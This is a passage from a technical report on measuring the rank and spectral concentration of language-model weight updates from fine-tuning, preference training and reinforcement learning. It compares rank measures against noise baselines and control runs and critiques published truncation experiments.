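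By the energy rank, the difference is spread out, because reaching 80% of the energy takes at least a fifth of the directions, which means hundreds or more in a model of this size. But 10% of the energy is a large share for ten directions. In a matrix with 5,000 equal singular values, any ten would hold 0.2%. If the top ten hold 10% of a matrix's energy, the strongest must hold at least 1%, so the stable rank cannot be above 100. If they hold 19%, it cannot be above 53. In a matrix with 5,000 directions, a stable rank of 100 is only 2% of the maximum, so an author who preferred that measure could reasonably have called the same difference highly concentrated.

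This spectrum is only indirect evidence about alignment updates. Zheng and colleagues compared two models that started from the same checkpoint and both went through reinforcement learning. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels any change that both runs made. The remaining difference includes random variation from each run as well as the effect of the reward. A strong direction that the two runs shared would be missing from it, so either run's own update could have a quite different rank. Their curves are also averages over layers, which can hide a few layers with much steeper spectra.

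### Cutoffs and software defaults

The threshold count depends on a cutoff that has no natural value. In the 100-value example, a cutoff of 10% of the largest singular value counts all 100 directions, and a cutoff of 11% counts one. Real spectra do not drop so suddenly, but the effect can still be large. Altaf tried three cutoffs on the supervised fine-tuning updates of two small models:

| Update | Cutoff 1% | Cutoff 5% | Cutoff 10% |
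|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 97% | 89% | 79% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 95% | 76% | 46% |

At a cutoff of 1%, both updates look nearly full-rank. At 10%, one still uses most of its directions and the other uses fewer than half. The energy rank has a similar weakness, because its 90% target is also a convention. In the example, the energy rank is 1 for a target of 50%, 81 for 90% and 99 for 99%.

Sometimes the cutoff comes from software, and the author never chooses it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a function called `matrix_rank` that counts the singular values above a tolerance. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, give its default as

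tolerance = max(m, n) × σ₁ × ε,

where ε is the relative precision of the number format. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in 32-bit numbers, ε is about 0.00000012 and the tolerance is 0.05% of the largest singular value, twenty times more lenient than the 1% cutoff. In 64-bit numbers, the tolerance is about a trillionth of the largest singular value. Converting the same weights to a finer format before calling the function can therefore raise their reported rank.

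The default tolerance is meant for testing whether a matrix is exactly rank-deficient, allowing for some calculation error. It does not allow for bf16 rounding, which is much coarser. The weight update from nearly any unrestricted fine-tuning run will come out close to full rank on this test. Altaf notes that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state their tolerance, so readers cannot tell how lenient their count was.

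Liu and colleagues do state the tolerance they used to measure rank. Their method, LIFT, trains about 5% of the weights at a time, choosing the entries that are largest after a low-rank approximation of the matrix. To test whether its updates exceed LoRA's rank limit, they measured rank at ten times the default tolerance, so as to exclude rounding error from computing the update. They found ranks far above LoRA's and close to those of full fine-tuning. The comparison with LoRA is reliable because LoRA's rank has a hard upper limit. The similarity to full fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because two updates can both have nearly full rank but very different amounts of energy in their largest singular values.

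Their tolerance also varies with the shape of the matrix. In Llama-2-7B, the model they measured, it would be about 0.5% of the largest singular value for the attention matrices and 1.3% for the longer MLP matrices, assuming 32-bit numbers. A difference in rank between the two kinds of matrix could come partly from this difference in tolerance.

### Absolute cutoffs

Some authors use a fixed number as the cutoff instead of a fraction of the largest singular value. *HYPERADAPT* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) introduces a fine-tuning method that only rescales the rows and columns of each pretrained matrix. To show that the method's updates are high-rank, Gurung and Campbell count each update's singular values of at least 0.01 and divide the count by the rank of the pretrained matrix. Shivagunde and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.1 for both weights and changes between checkpoints.

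An absolute cutoff can be reasonable, since a direction with strength 0.01 can change a layer's output by at most 1% of the length of the input, and one might ignore anything weaker. But the count then depends on the size of the update as well as its shape. If the 100-value example is multiplied by 0.005, its singular values become 0.05 and 0.005, and the count at a cutoff of 0.01 drops from 100 to 1, while all five measures defined above stay the same.

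This matters for alignment because preference updates are often small. Altaf's DPO update, which had a total size of 1.37, had an energy of about 1.88 over 168 matrices, or 0.011 per matrix. A direction at Gurung and Campbell's cutoff of 0.01 has an energy of 0.0001, so on average at most 112 directions per matrix can reach the cutoff, although most of the matrices have 896. The relative threshold count for the same update is 97% of the maximum. With Gurung and Campbell's cutoff, preference training would look low-rank compared with supervised fine-tuning just because it changed the weights less.

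### Averaging over matrices

The matrices that go into a whole-model average differ in shape. Dividing each matrix's measured rank by its maximum rank puts the matrices on a common scale from 0 to 1, but it can also create differences between them. In Altaf's supervised update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the query and value matrices, two of the four kinds in the attention component, have similar stable ranks of about 29 and 32 directions. Their maximum ranks are 896 and 128, so division gives 3.2% for the query matrices and 25.1% for the value matrices, which makes the value updates look far less concentrated.

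Neither version is wrong, since a matrix that uses 32 of 128 possible directions uses a larger share of its capacity than one that uses 29 of 896. Comparing them with random matrices doesn't show which version is better either, because the stable rank of random matrices as a share of the maximum also varies with shape, from about 0.25 to 0.53 in this model. But an unweighted average gives a small matrix as much influence as a large one. The value matrices hold less than 1% of the weights that Altaf measured, but leaving them out would lower the model's average stable rank from 9.7% to 7.1%.

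The order of the calculation also matters. Averaging the stable ranks of the individual matrices in this update gives about 52, while dividing one by the strongest direction's average share of the energy (4.2%) gives 24. The first figure is higher because a few matrices with very even spectra raise an average of stable ranks much more than they lower an average of energy shares. Authors who report "average concentration" therefore need to state which quantity they averaged. A breakdown by matrix type is better still, and takes only seven numbers for this model.

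### Weighting by activations

All the measures so far treat every input direction as equally important, but in a trained network the activations that reach a layer are much larger along some directions than others. A weight change that acts only on inputs that never occur has no effect on the output.

Tariq, Raza and Son (2026), in *SAD-LoRA*, take account of this by weighting the update before decomposing it. Let x be an input to the layer and let Σₓ be the average of xxᵀ over a dataset, a matrix that records how large the inputs are along each direction and how they vary together. The average squared change in the layer's output is then

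average of ‖ΔW x‖² = energy of ΔW Σₓ^(1/2).

The singular values of ΔW Σₓ^(1/2) therefore measure how strongly the update acts on the inputs the layer receives. Tariq and colleagues use them to choose the directions of a LoRA adapter that learns from another model. They argue that this choice should be based on the weighted matrix rather than on ΔW alone.

Weighting by the inputs can change whether an update looks low-rank. In the 100-value example, suppose that inputs are typically a tenth as large along the strong direction as along the other 99, and that their components along these directions are uncorrelated. The weighted singular values are then all equal, and the stable rank rises from 2 to 100. With the same weights but inputs ten times larger along the strong direction, the stable rank falls to 1.01. An alignment update could likewise have a low stable rank on harmful requests and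 a high one on ordinary requests, so the result depends on the choice of prompts.

Instead of building Σₓ, Tariq and colleagues multiply ΔW by a sample of activations and decompose the product. The rank of that product cannot exceed the number of activations in the sample, so 200 activations would limit any count to 200, however many directions the update has. They also subtract the average activation first, which removes the part of the output change that is the same for every input. The equation above includes that part, which could matter for an update that pushes all outputs the same way.

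Unweighted measures are still the right choice for describing the weights themselves, or how well a smaller matrix could approximate them. The weighted version better reflects what the update does to a model in use, but it covers only one layer at a time, and a small change in one layer's output can have a large effect later in the network.

### What to report

A statement such as "the effective rank of the update was 80%" omits most of what a reader needs to repeat the measurement. The report should identify both checkpoints by their exact revisions and list the types of matrix included. It should give the formula, since "effective rank" can refer to several of these measures and even the entropy version has squared and unsquared forms. A count should be reported with its cutoff and whether that cutoff is absolute or relative, and an average with its unit (directions or a fraction of the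 maximum) and the weight each matrix received. The report should also state the number format used for the decomposition and, if activations were involved, the dataset, the sample size and any centring.

An adequate statement for Altaf's update would be "The stable rank of the difference between the supervised fine-tuned model and Qwen2.5-0.5B base was 9.7% of the maximum. Both sets of weights were in fp32, and the figure is averaged equally over all 168 attention and MLP matrices, without activation weighting." It would be better with at least one measure from the other end of the range, such as the 90% energy rank of 54%. Altaf does not recommend the stable rank over the alternatives, partly because it depends heavily on a single direction.

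Publishing the singular values is better than publishing any summary of them. A reader could use them to calculate all five measures at any cutoff, though the activation-weighted measures also require the singular directions and the inputs. The full set for this model would take up less than half a megabyte, compared with about 1.4 gigabytes for the update itself. Altaf plans to release the singular values for every update in the study.

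## Comparing the result with noise and with ordinary fine-tuning

A rank value means little without its noise baseline and a matched control. The SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a threshold count of 97% of the maximum, and Altaf at first concluded that it uses nearly every available direction, because subtracting one set of random starting weights from another gives a similar count, 99.6%. The stable rank of the same update is 9.7% of the maximum, which suggests that the update is very concentrated, but the baseline for comparison is 43.6%, the stable rank of a matrix with no structure for this model.

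### What a random matrix gives

Suppose that every entry of an m-by-n matrix is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance one. The energy of the matrix is then close to mn, because it is the sum of mn squares that average one. The largest singular value is close to √m + √n. Dividing the energy by the square of that value gives the expected stable rank:

mn / (√m + √n)²

Two of the matrix shapes in Qwen2.5-0.5B show how much this depends on shape:

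```
896 × 896:   802,816 / (29.93 + 29.93)²  =  224 directions   (25.0% of 896)
128 × 896:   114,688 / (11.31 + 29.93)²  =   67 directions   (52.7% of 128)
```

Scaling all the entries doesn't change the result, because the energy and the squared singular value change by the same factor. Altaf checked the formula against pairs of random initialisations and found averages of about 25% and 54% for these two shapes.

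The figure for the largest singular value comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how the singular values of a large random matrix are distributed. Their histogram approaches a fixed curve with a sharp edge at each end. The curve depends only on the variance of the entries, which don't have to be Gaussian, and the ratio of rows to columns. In a square matrix, the singular values range from almost zero to 2√n. In a long, thin one, they lie between √n − √m and √n + √m, which for the 128-by-896 shape means between 18.6 and 41.2. The strongest direction there is only about twice as strong as the weakest, which is why the stable rank is a larger share of the maximum. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) plots the curve for matrices with 4,000 rows and between 4,000 and 16,000 columns, and its shape changes visibly over that range. A single baseline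 for a whole model would therefore be wrong for most of its matrices.

The law also gives baselines for the other measures. In a random square matrix, about 1.3% of the singular values fall below 1% of the largest, so the threshold count is 98.7% of the maximum. About 51% of the directions hold 90% of the energy.

The best-known claim that fine-tuning is high-rank comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman and colleagues studied a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix from Llama-2-7B after further pretraining on code, and found that more than 1,500 directions were needed to hold 90% of the update's energy. A random matrix of that size needs about 2,090, so the update may be high-rank, but by this measure it is not very far from noise. Biderman and colleagues made their own comparison with noise by adding a weak Gaussian matrix to another Gaussian matrix. The singular values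 hardly changed, and they concluded that there was nothing extraordinary about the spectra of fully fine-tuned weights. But that comparison was about the full weight matrix, and the update is only a small part of it. They also caution that they analysed only continued pretraining, and that instruction tuning might produce updates of lower rank.

A good overall fit to the law can hide structure too. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) compared the law with the fine-tuning update of one 8,192-by-3,072 matrix in Llama-3.2-3B. Their fit score, which is 100% minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 93.1%. Yet 30 singular values were above a threshold slightly higher than the upper edge of the noise. Thirty directions are about 1% of 3,072, so they can lower the score by only about one point, however strong they are. Abro and Tahir treat the other 3,042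 directions as residue from the randomness of training. The fit alone cannot establish that, because a useful change spread thinly over many directions could produce nearly the same histogram.

### How far below noise an update sits

To find out how much the choice of measure matters, Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The SFT runs made three passes (epochs) through 10,000 examples of instructions with answers. For each measure, the gap to noise is one minus the ratio of the update's average to the random matrices' average. A gap of zero means the update looks like noise. All values in the table except the gap are percentages of the maximum rank.

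| Measure, for Qwen2.5-0.5B | SFT update | Noise | Gap | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 2% | 97.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 12% | 84.6% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 24% | 59.0% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 49% | 53.7% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 78% | 17.8% |

All five measures use the same singular values. On SmolLM2-360M the range is even wider, from under 5% for the threshold count to 93% for the stable rank.

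Altaf points out that the gap must grow down the table for any matrix whose strongest directions hold more of the energy than they would in noise, because the lower rows give those directions more weight. The steady increase is therefore not a finding about fine-tuning. The table is useful for showing how large the disagreement can get, although the gaps are only roughly comparable between rows. For example, the 10% cutoff for the threshold count raises its gap on Qwen from 2% to 18%.

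The update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that holds most of the energy. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% in noise. A single outlier does not explain the low stable rank, since dropping the strongest direction from every matrix raises it only to 12.6%, compared with 44.0% for noise treated the same way. The gap varies by type of matrix, and is 87% for the query matrices and 53% for the value matrices.

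Matrices that come out of training easily fall below noise. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new domains, notes that trained weight matrices in general deviate strongly from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Even the difference between the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints falls far below noise. Altaf therefore added the model's own pretrained weights as a harder reference. The stable rank of the updates was still about half that of the pretrained weights on Qwen, and 75% to 86% lower on SmolLM2. In Qwen's down projections (the last matrix of each MLP), however, the SFT update and the pretrained weights were level, at about 14%. The threshold count did not distinguish the updates from the pretrained weights, since both came to 97% or 98%.

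### Wikipedia, code and scrambled text

Fine-tuning updates are more concentrated than noise and, on average, more concentrated than the weights they change. This concentration is a sign of alignment only if it is absent or weaker when the training data contain no alignment material. Altaf trained the same two models on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each one shuffled. These runs used the same optimiser settings as SFT and the same number of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), just under two million per epoch.

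| Stable rank, % of maximum | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Wikipedia | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Python code | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Python code, as many steps as SFT | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained weights | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Noise | 43.6 | 35.4 |

On Qwen, the differences between training on instructions, Wikipedia and code are all under half a percentage point, and none is distinguishable from zero given the variation between layers. On SmolLM2, the differences are small but real, since repeating a run with a different random seed and data sample changed the result by at most 0.03 points. Instruction tuning falls between Wikipedia and code. The training data do affect the shape of an update, but these numbers are not enough to identify the instruction-tuned model.

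The table has two rows for code because no single code run can match SFT in both tokens and optimiser steps. Python files are long, so with equal tokens the code runs took about 700 steps, against more than 1,800 for SFT. Matching the steps required about two and a half times as many tokens. The step-matched update moved further from SFT on both models, so the shorter training of the token-matched runs does not explain the difference on SmolLM2. One mismatch remains, because the SFT runs computed the training loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token.

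Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update. Its strongest direction held 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text beyond how often each word occurs, and Qwen predicted it poorly, with an average training loss of 5.4 over the run, against 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia text. Altaf suspected that the update mainly pushed the model towards common words, and found that its top directions did line up with word frequency in the later layers. But the top directions of the SFT and code updates did too, so the result remains unexplained. It counts against treating a concentrated update as a sign of a precise, targeted change.

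Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update and measured how much two runs shared them, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. On SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data scored between 0.34 and 0.51, while runs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia or code) scored 0.12 or 0.13. The stable ranks of all those runs were within about 1.4 points of one another. The data therefore clearly affected which directions changed, but had much less effect on how evenly the energy was spread among them. Researchers looking for a mark of alignment in the weights will probably learn more from the directions than from the stable rank.

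### Preference training with the labels swapped

Instruction data might be too ordinary to have a detectable effect on the weights, and preference training is closer to what people usually mean by alignment. Altaf took the Qwen model after SFT and trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A control run used the same pairs for the same number of steps, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them, so that there was no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run with a different seed and sample did so 74% of the time. The control model did so 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

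Training on real preferences and on swapped ones produced nearly indistinguishable updates. They were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5%, against 43.6% for noise. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between the two DPO runs with real labels.

The result for the shape of the update is convincing, at least for this model. If a run that learned no preference gives the same spectrum, the spectrum is not evidence that a model has learned preferences, or that it has learned them shallowly. The result for the directions is less certain. The control used the same pairs as the first DPO run, half of them with the same labels, while the second DPO run used a different sample. Shared text could have raised the control's overlap with the first run by about as much as the lack of learned preferences lowered it. Running DPO twice on identical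 pairs with different seeds would give a cleaner comparison. The models also learned only modest preferences, and stronger preference training might produce updates that differ more from the control's.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Paul made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, most of them by training, and gave a simple classifier features of each layer's singular values and directions. The classifier perfectly separated adapters trained with DPO to prefer harmful answers from those trained with DPO to prefer unhelpful ones. In a pilot with only six adapters, measures of shape such as the stable rank were enough.

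Much of this is compatible with Altaf's findings. In the full experiment, features describing directions carried ten times the weight of features describing shape. An earlier trial compared adapters trained on harmful answers with adapters trained on good ones. After 600 steps, when the two sets differed most in behaviour, their average size, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of each other. The sets differed in the pattern across layers, which is lost when averaging over the whole model.

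The evidence that the *objective* caused the differences the classifier detected is weaker. The harmful and unhelpful adapters learned from different sets of conversations, so the classifier may have separated the topics. Paul also used one random seed for all the DPO adapters, and those with the same objective differed mainly in how long they had trained, so they are more like snapshots of two training runs than independent examples. The test set for this comparison contained five adapters. A control with swapped labels, like Altaf's, would show whether the classifier was detecting the preference or the text.

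### Thirteen released updates

Companies train their released models for much longer and on more varied data than any of these experiments did. Altaf measured thirteen updates from this kind of training, comparing each matrix with one Gaussian matrix of the same shape. The last column of the table gives the average number of directions per matrix that are stronger than any direction in a random matrix of the same energy.

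| Released update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 97.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 96.4% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 95.9% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 99.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 96.9% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 100 |
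| Qwen3-0.6B, base to instruct | 98.9% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 98.0% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 93.9% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 137 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 90.8% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 114 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, from base | 98.1% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from base | 98.7% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 66 |
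| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from base | 99.0% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 61 |

All thirteen updates show the same pattern of strong directions with a long tail. The updates from the two later OLMo stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, are mostly rounding error outside their strongest directions, so their apparent concentration does not prove that these kinds of training are unusually concentrated. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them.

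The last three rows show models that Qwen's developers specialised for code or mathematics. The code model's update is more concentrated than the instruct model's at 0.5 billion parameters, but much less concentrated at 1.5 billion. These comparisons are loose because the specialist updates are about as large as the weights. Even so, concentration does not separate the instruct models from the rest. The training recipe appears to matter more. The released instruct update of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 28%, whereas Altaf's own instruction tuning of the same base gave 9.7%. Altaf cannot explain this difference, which is far larger than the difference between training on instructions and training on Wikipedia.

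The measurements carry over to released models with 8 billion parameters, but the conclusion about alignment rests on controlled runs with two models of half a billion parameters or fewer. Most conditions had two seeds, and the scrambled text had one. In these runs, only Qwen2.5-0.5B received preference training, and no run used reinforcement learning or a dataset built to teach refusals. It is reasonable to guess that the result extends to safety training, since it would be odd if refusals alone left a distinctive spectrum, but confirming this would require fine-tuning the same model separately on refusals and on matched harmless data.

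### Measuring the weights instead of the update

Some researchers compare the rank of the full weight matrix W before and after training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, did this with the entropy effective rank for seven pairs of Llama and Qwen3 models and found almost identical values. For example, one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B had an effective rank of 935 in both the base and the instruct version. The average over all matrices was about 85% of the maximum. They took the similarity as support for the idea that post-training is superficial, meaning that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and afterwards learns mainly which format to answer in. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the singular directions of the weights, and they designed a method for editing updates on that basis.

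The effective rank is calculated from the singular values alone, so it cannot support a conclusion about directions. For example, shuffling the rows of a weight matrix would send each output of the layer to the wrong place, but the singular values would not change and the effective rank would still be 935.

The post-training update of Qwen3-8B is also small, at 8.4% of the size of the weights and only 0.7% of their energy. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so large singular values hardly change, whatever the update does. Small ones can change more in proportion, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how far the effective rank could move.

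Fine-tuning in general tends to leave a model's spectrum stable. Shuttleworth and colleagues report in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) that fully fine-tuned models remain spectrally similar to the pretrained model. In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language and vision models on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The singular values and leading singular directions mostly stayed the same, mainly because the updates were small compared with the weights. In some cases a large update also left the leading directions in place, because it ran along them. Yu and colleagues also found evidence that the preserved directions matter. In a BERT model, replacing the fine-tuned directions with the pretrained ones barely reduced performance, while replacing them with random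 ones did serious damage. Wu's conclusion about directions may therefore be partly right, but it needs this kind of evidence.

Altaf tested the argument by comparing how post-training and random updates change the effective rank of W. The original measurement held up, with post-training changing the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. But across all seven base-and-instruct pairs, neither the real update nor a random one of the same size changed it by more than 0.5%, so a small change does not by itself distinguish post-training from noise. The random updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones did, which shows that post-training is not just noise.

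The random updates badly damaged the models. Qwen3-0.6B base correctly answered 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Altaf added a Gaussian update to each matrix, the same size as the real update to that matrix, and accuracy fell to 4.1% for one random draw and 4.8% for another. Some of the damaged models' answers reached the length limit, but only 7% to 8% of the finished answers were right, compared with 63% before. The instruct model fell from 64.5% to 11.9% after the same treatment. The effective rank of W stays almost unchanged under these damaging updates, as it does under the real update that turns the base model into a working assistant. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) reports a related result, in which the harm from adding random Gaussian matrices depended on their size and not on whether their rank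 was 4 or 256.

These results show only that the effective rank of W is nearly the same after superficial, deep and destructive changes, not that post-training is deep. The damage test covers one model and one task, but one clear case is enough to show that behaviour can change substantially while the effective rank stays the same.

In one version of the experiment, Altaf built an update with exactly the same singular values as the real one but with random directions, and accuracy fell to 5.8%. Every rank measure of ΔW, from the threshold count to the stable rank, is identical for the two updates because these measures depend only on the singular values.

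## Testing what the strongest directions do

Updates with identical singular values can have very different effects, so to find out what an update does, researchers test its directions by editing the weights and running the edited model. One resulting claim is that a single direction per matrix accounts for nearly everything a model learned from reinforcement learning. But most of these edits also change the size of the update or of its parts, and size alone can alter behaviour substantially.

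### Truncation and projection

Truncation keeps the k strongest directions of an update and discards the rest. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the output and input directions that belong to the singular value σᵢ, the truncated update is

ΔW_k = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

and the model to test has the weights W(base) + ΔW_k. If it behaves like the aligned model, those k directions are sufficient for the behaviour. Subtracting ΔW_k from the aligned model instead tests whether they are necessary. Perin and colleagues' experiment with six directions per matrix was a test of sufficiency.

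Projection uses the directions of one update to divide up another. Let T be the update from some later fine-tuning, and let U_k be the matrix whose columns are the k strongest output directions of ΔW. The part of T that lies in their subspace, and the part that lies outside it, are

inside = U_k U_kᵀ T

outside = T − U_k U_kᵀ T.

The 2-by-2 update from the start of this report has (1, 1) as its strongest output direction. Suppose that later training changes only the top-left weight, by 2. Projecting that change onto the direction gives

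```
   T          inside        outside
| 2  0 |     | 1  0 |     |  1  0 |
| 0  0 |  =  | 1  0 |  +  | -1  0 |
```

The energy of T is 4, and each part has an energy of 2. A random subspace would also be expected to contain half the energy, because k random directions in an m-dimensional output space contain, on average, k/m of any update's energy. Projection therefore changes both the size and the direction of an update. Separating these two effects requires a random subspace that keeps the same amount of energy.

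### One direction per matrix

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning. They kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. On average, the edited models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. For three of the reinforcement learning algorithms, the edited model sometimes did better than the fully trained one.

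Other kinds of training gave very different results. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. DAPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning, and distillation trains one model on another's outputs or judgements. The enlargement factors follow from the shares in the third column.

| Training | Average size of update | Strongest direction's share of that size | Enlargement | Relative accuracy, strongest direction | Relative accuracy, strongest 90% of directions |
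|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 5 times | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 9 times | 62% | 93% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 10 times | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 13 times | 2.5% | 47% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 8 times | 1.5% | 23% |

Relative accuracy is the edited model's accuracy divided by the trained model's, although Cai and colleagues describe the 99% as a share of the performance gains. Base models can already solve many of the problems, so the two measures can differ widely. If a base model solves 60% and the trained model 80%, an edited model that recovers none of the gain still has a relative accuracy of 75%. The figure of 62% for DPO could therefore mean that the edited model recovered none of the gain. The difference matters much less near 100%. In the same example, a relative accuracy of 99% would mean recovering 96%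 of the gain. A test on Kuhn poker, a simple card game, is clearer because the model started out so weak. It won 3% of games after the first twentieth of its training and 65% at the end, and with only the strongest direction it won 62%.

The SFT result is harder to interpret. A relative accuracy of 2.5% means that the edited model solved at most 2.5% of the problems. The same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 62% of them after a twentieth of its DAPO training, so its accuracy was probably far above 2.5% before that training began. The edit seems to have broken the model rather than just failed to transfer what SFT had taught it.

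Rank may not be the cause of the accuracy loss. In Altaf's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, deleting the weakest 17% of the directions in the post-training update removed 1.1% of its energy and had no measurable effect on mathematics. But in the SFT model that Cai and colleagues edited, removing only the weakest 10% reduced accuracy by more than half. This may be because the rebuilt model lacked other parts of the update, such as changes to the embeddings, the table that turns words into vectors. Cai and colleagues found that SFT and offline distillation shifted the embeddings noticeably, while reinforcement learning hardly moved them. Any truncation study should test for this by restoring 100% of the directions and checking that the trained model's accuracy returns.

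### Selecting a direction and amplifying it

The enlargement factor is the size of the whole update divided by the size of its strongest direction:

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁

This factor is the square root of the stable rank. Cai and colleagues write it with the "L2 norm", which for a matrix often means the largest singular value. The factor would then always be 1, so they must mean the square root of the energy. In the DAPO update, the strongest direction has 19.3% of the size, which gives a factor of about 5.2, but only about 3.7% of the energy.

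The test therefore amplifies a direction as well as selecting it, and it amplifies most when the update's energy is most spread out. Among the five kinds of training in the table, SFT had the smallest share of its energy in its strongest direction, so that direction was enlarged the most. SFT's original update was also about a thousand times the size of DAPO's. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning on this test therefore mixes differences in rank with differences in the size of the edit.

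Cai and colleagues also varied the enlargement. As they increased it, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked at about 0.7 of the full factor, which is still 3.6 times the strength that training gave the direction (0.19 on the same scale). In a follow-up paper, one of these researchers and new co-authors write that the direction would be too weak to have an effect without the enlargement.

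A direction that improves reasoning when amplified must have something to do with reasoning, since most strong random changes damage the model. But the improvement does not show that the trained model relies on that direction. Cai and colleagues found that several other strong directions, tested one at a time, also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest one did. If several directions can each produce much of the improvement, removing one might reduce reasoning performance only slightly.

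The base model also seems to need only a little help. When Cai and colleagues gave it the first 20 tokens of the edited model's answer and let it continue alone, it came close to the fully trained model's accuracy. Many different edits might provide that help, so it is important to compare the chosen direction with alternatives. Four controls would help separate selection from amplification. The sizes below are for the DAPO update.

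| Change added to the base model | Size relative to ΔW | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest direction at its original strength | 19% | The direction is sufficient as training left it |
| The whole update multiplied by 0.19 | 19% | A small update is sufficient without selecting directions |
| A random direction at full size | 100% | The choice of direction matters little |
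| Everything except the strongest direction | 98% | The strongest direction is not necessary |

The experiment with different enlargements partly provides the first control. The tests of other single directions are related to the third, but those directions also came from training. Cai and colleagues do not report the second or the fourth.

### The 2026 follow-ups

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced the accumulated update with its strongest direction every ten steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training from there. They did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. Both runs earned visibly lower rewards in training than ordinary runs, but their test accuracy was only slightly lower. The researchers take this as a sign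 that the other directions mostly help the model fit its training problems.

They also reran a set of general tests, outside mathematics, on five finished models, keeping only the enlarged strongest direction in each. In four of them, scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell by about four points, and scores on a general knowledge test by about three. The reported errors are one to two points per score, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single drop. The fifth model improved from 45% to 66% on SafetyBench, but its training had included two stages of SFT, and discarding most of its update may have undone damage from those stages.

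Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded directions maintain safety and general knowledge. The enlarged direction might instead be lowering the scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting model for one of the five, scored 78.3% on SafetyBench. The score was 77.4% after reinforcement learning and 73.2% with only the enlarged direction. If that is the right starting model, it had its safety knowledge before any update, so discarding part of the update could not have removed that knowledge, and the remaining direction or its enlargement must have lowered the score. The discarded directions may have offset this harm in the fully trained model, or the harm may appear only after a fivefold enlargement. Testing the direction at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations. SafetyBench measures whether a model recognises safe answers, not whether it refuses harmful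 requests.

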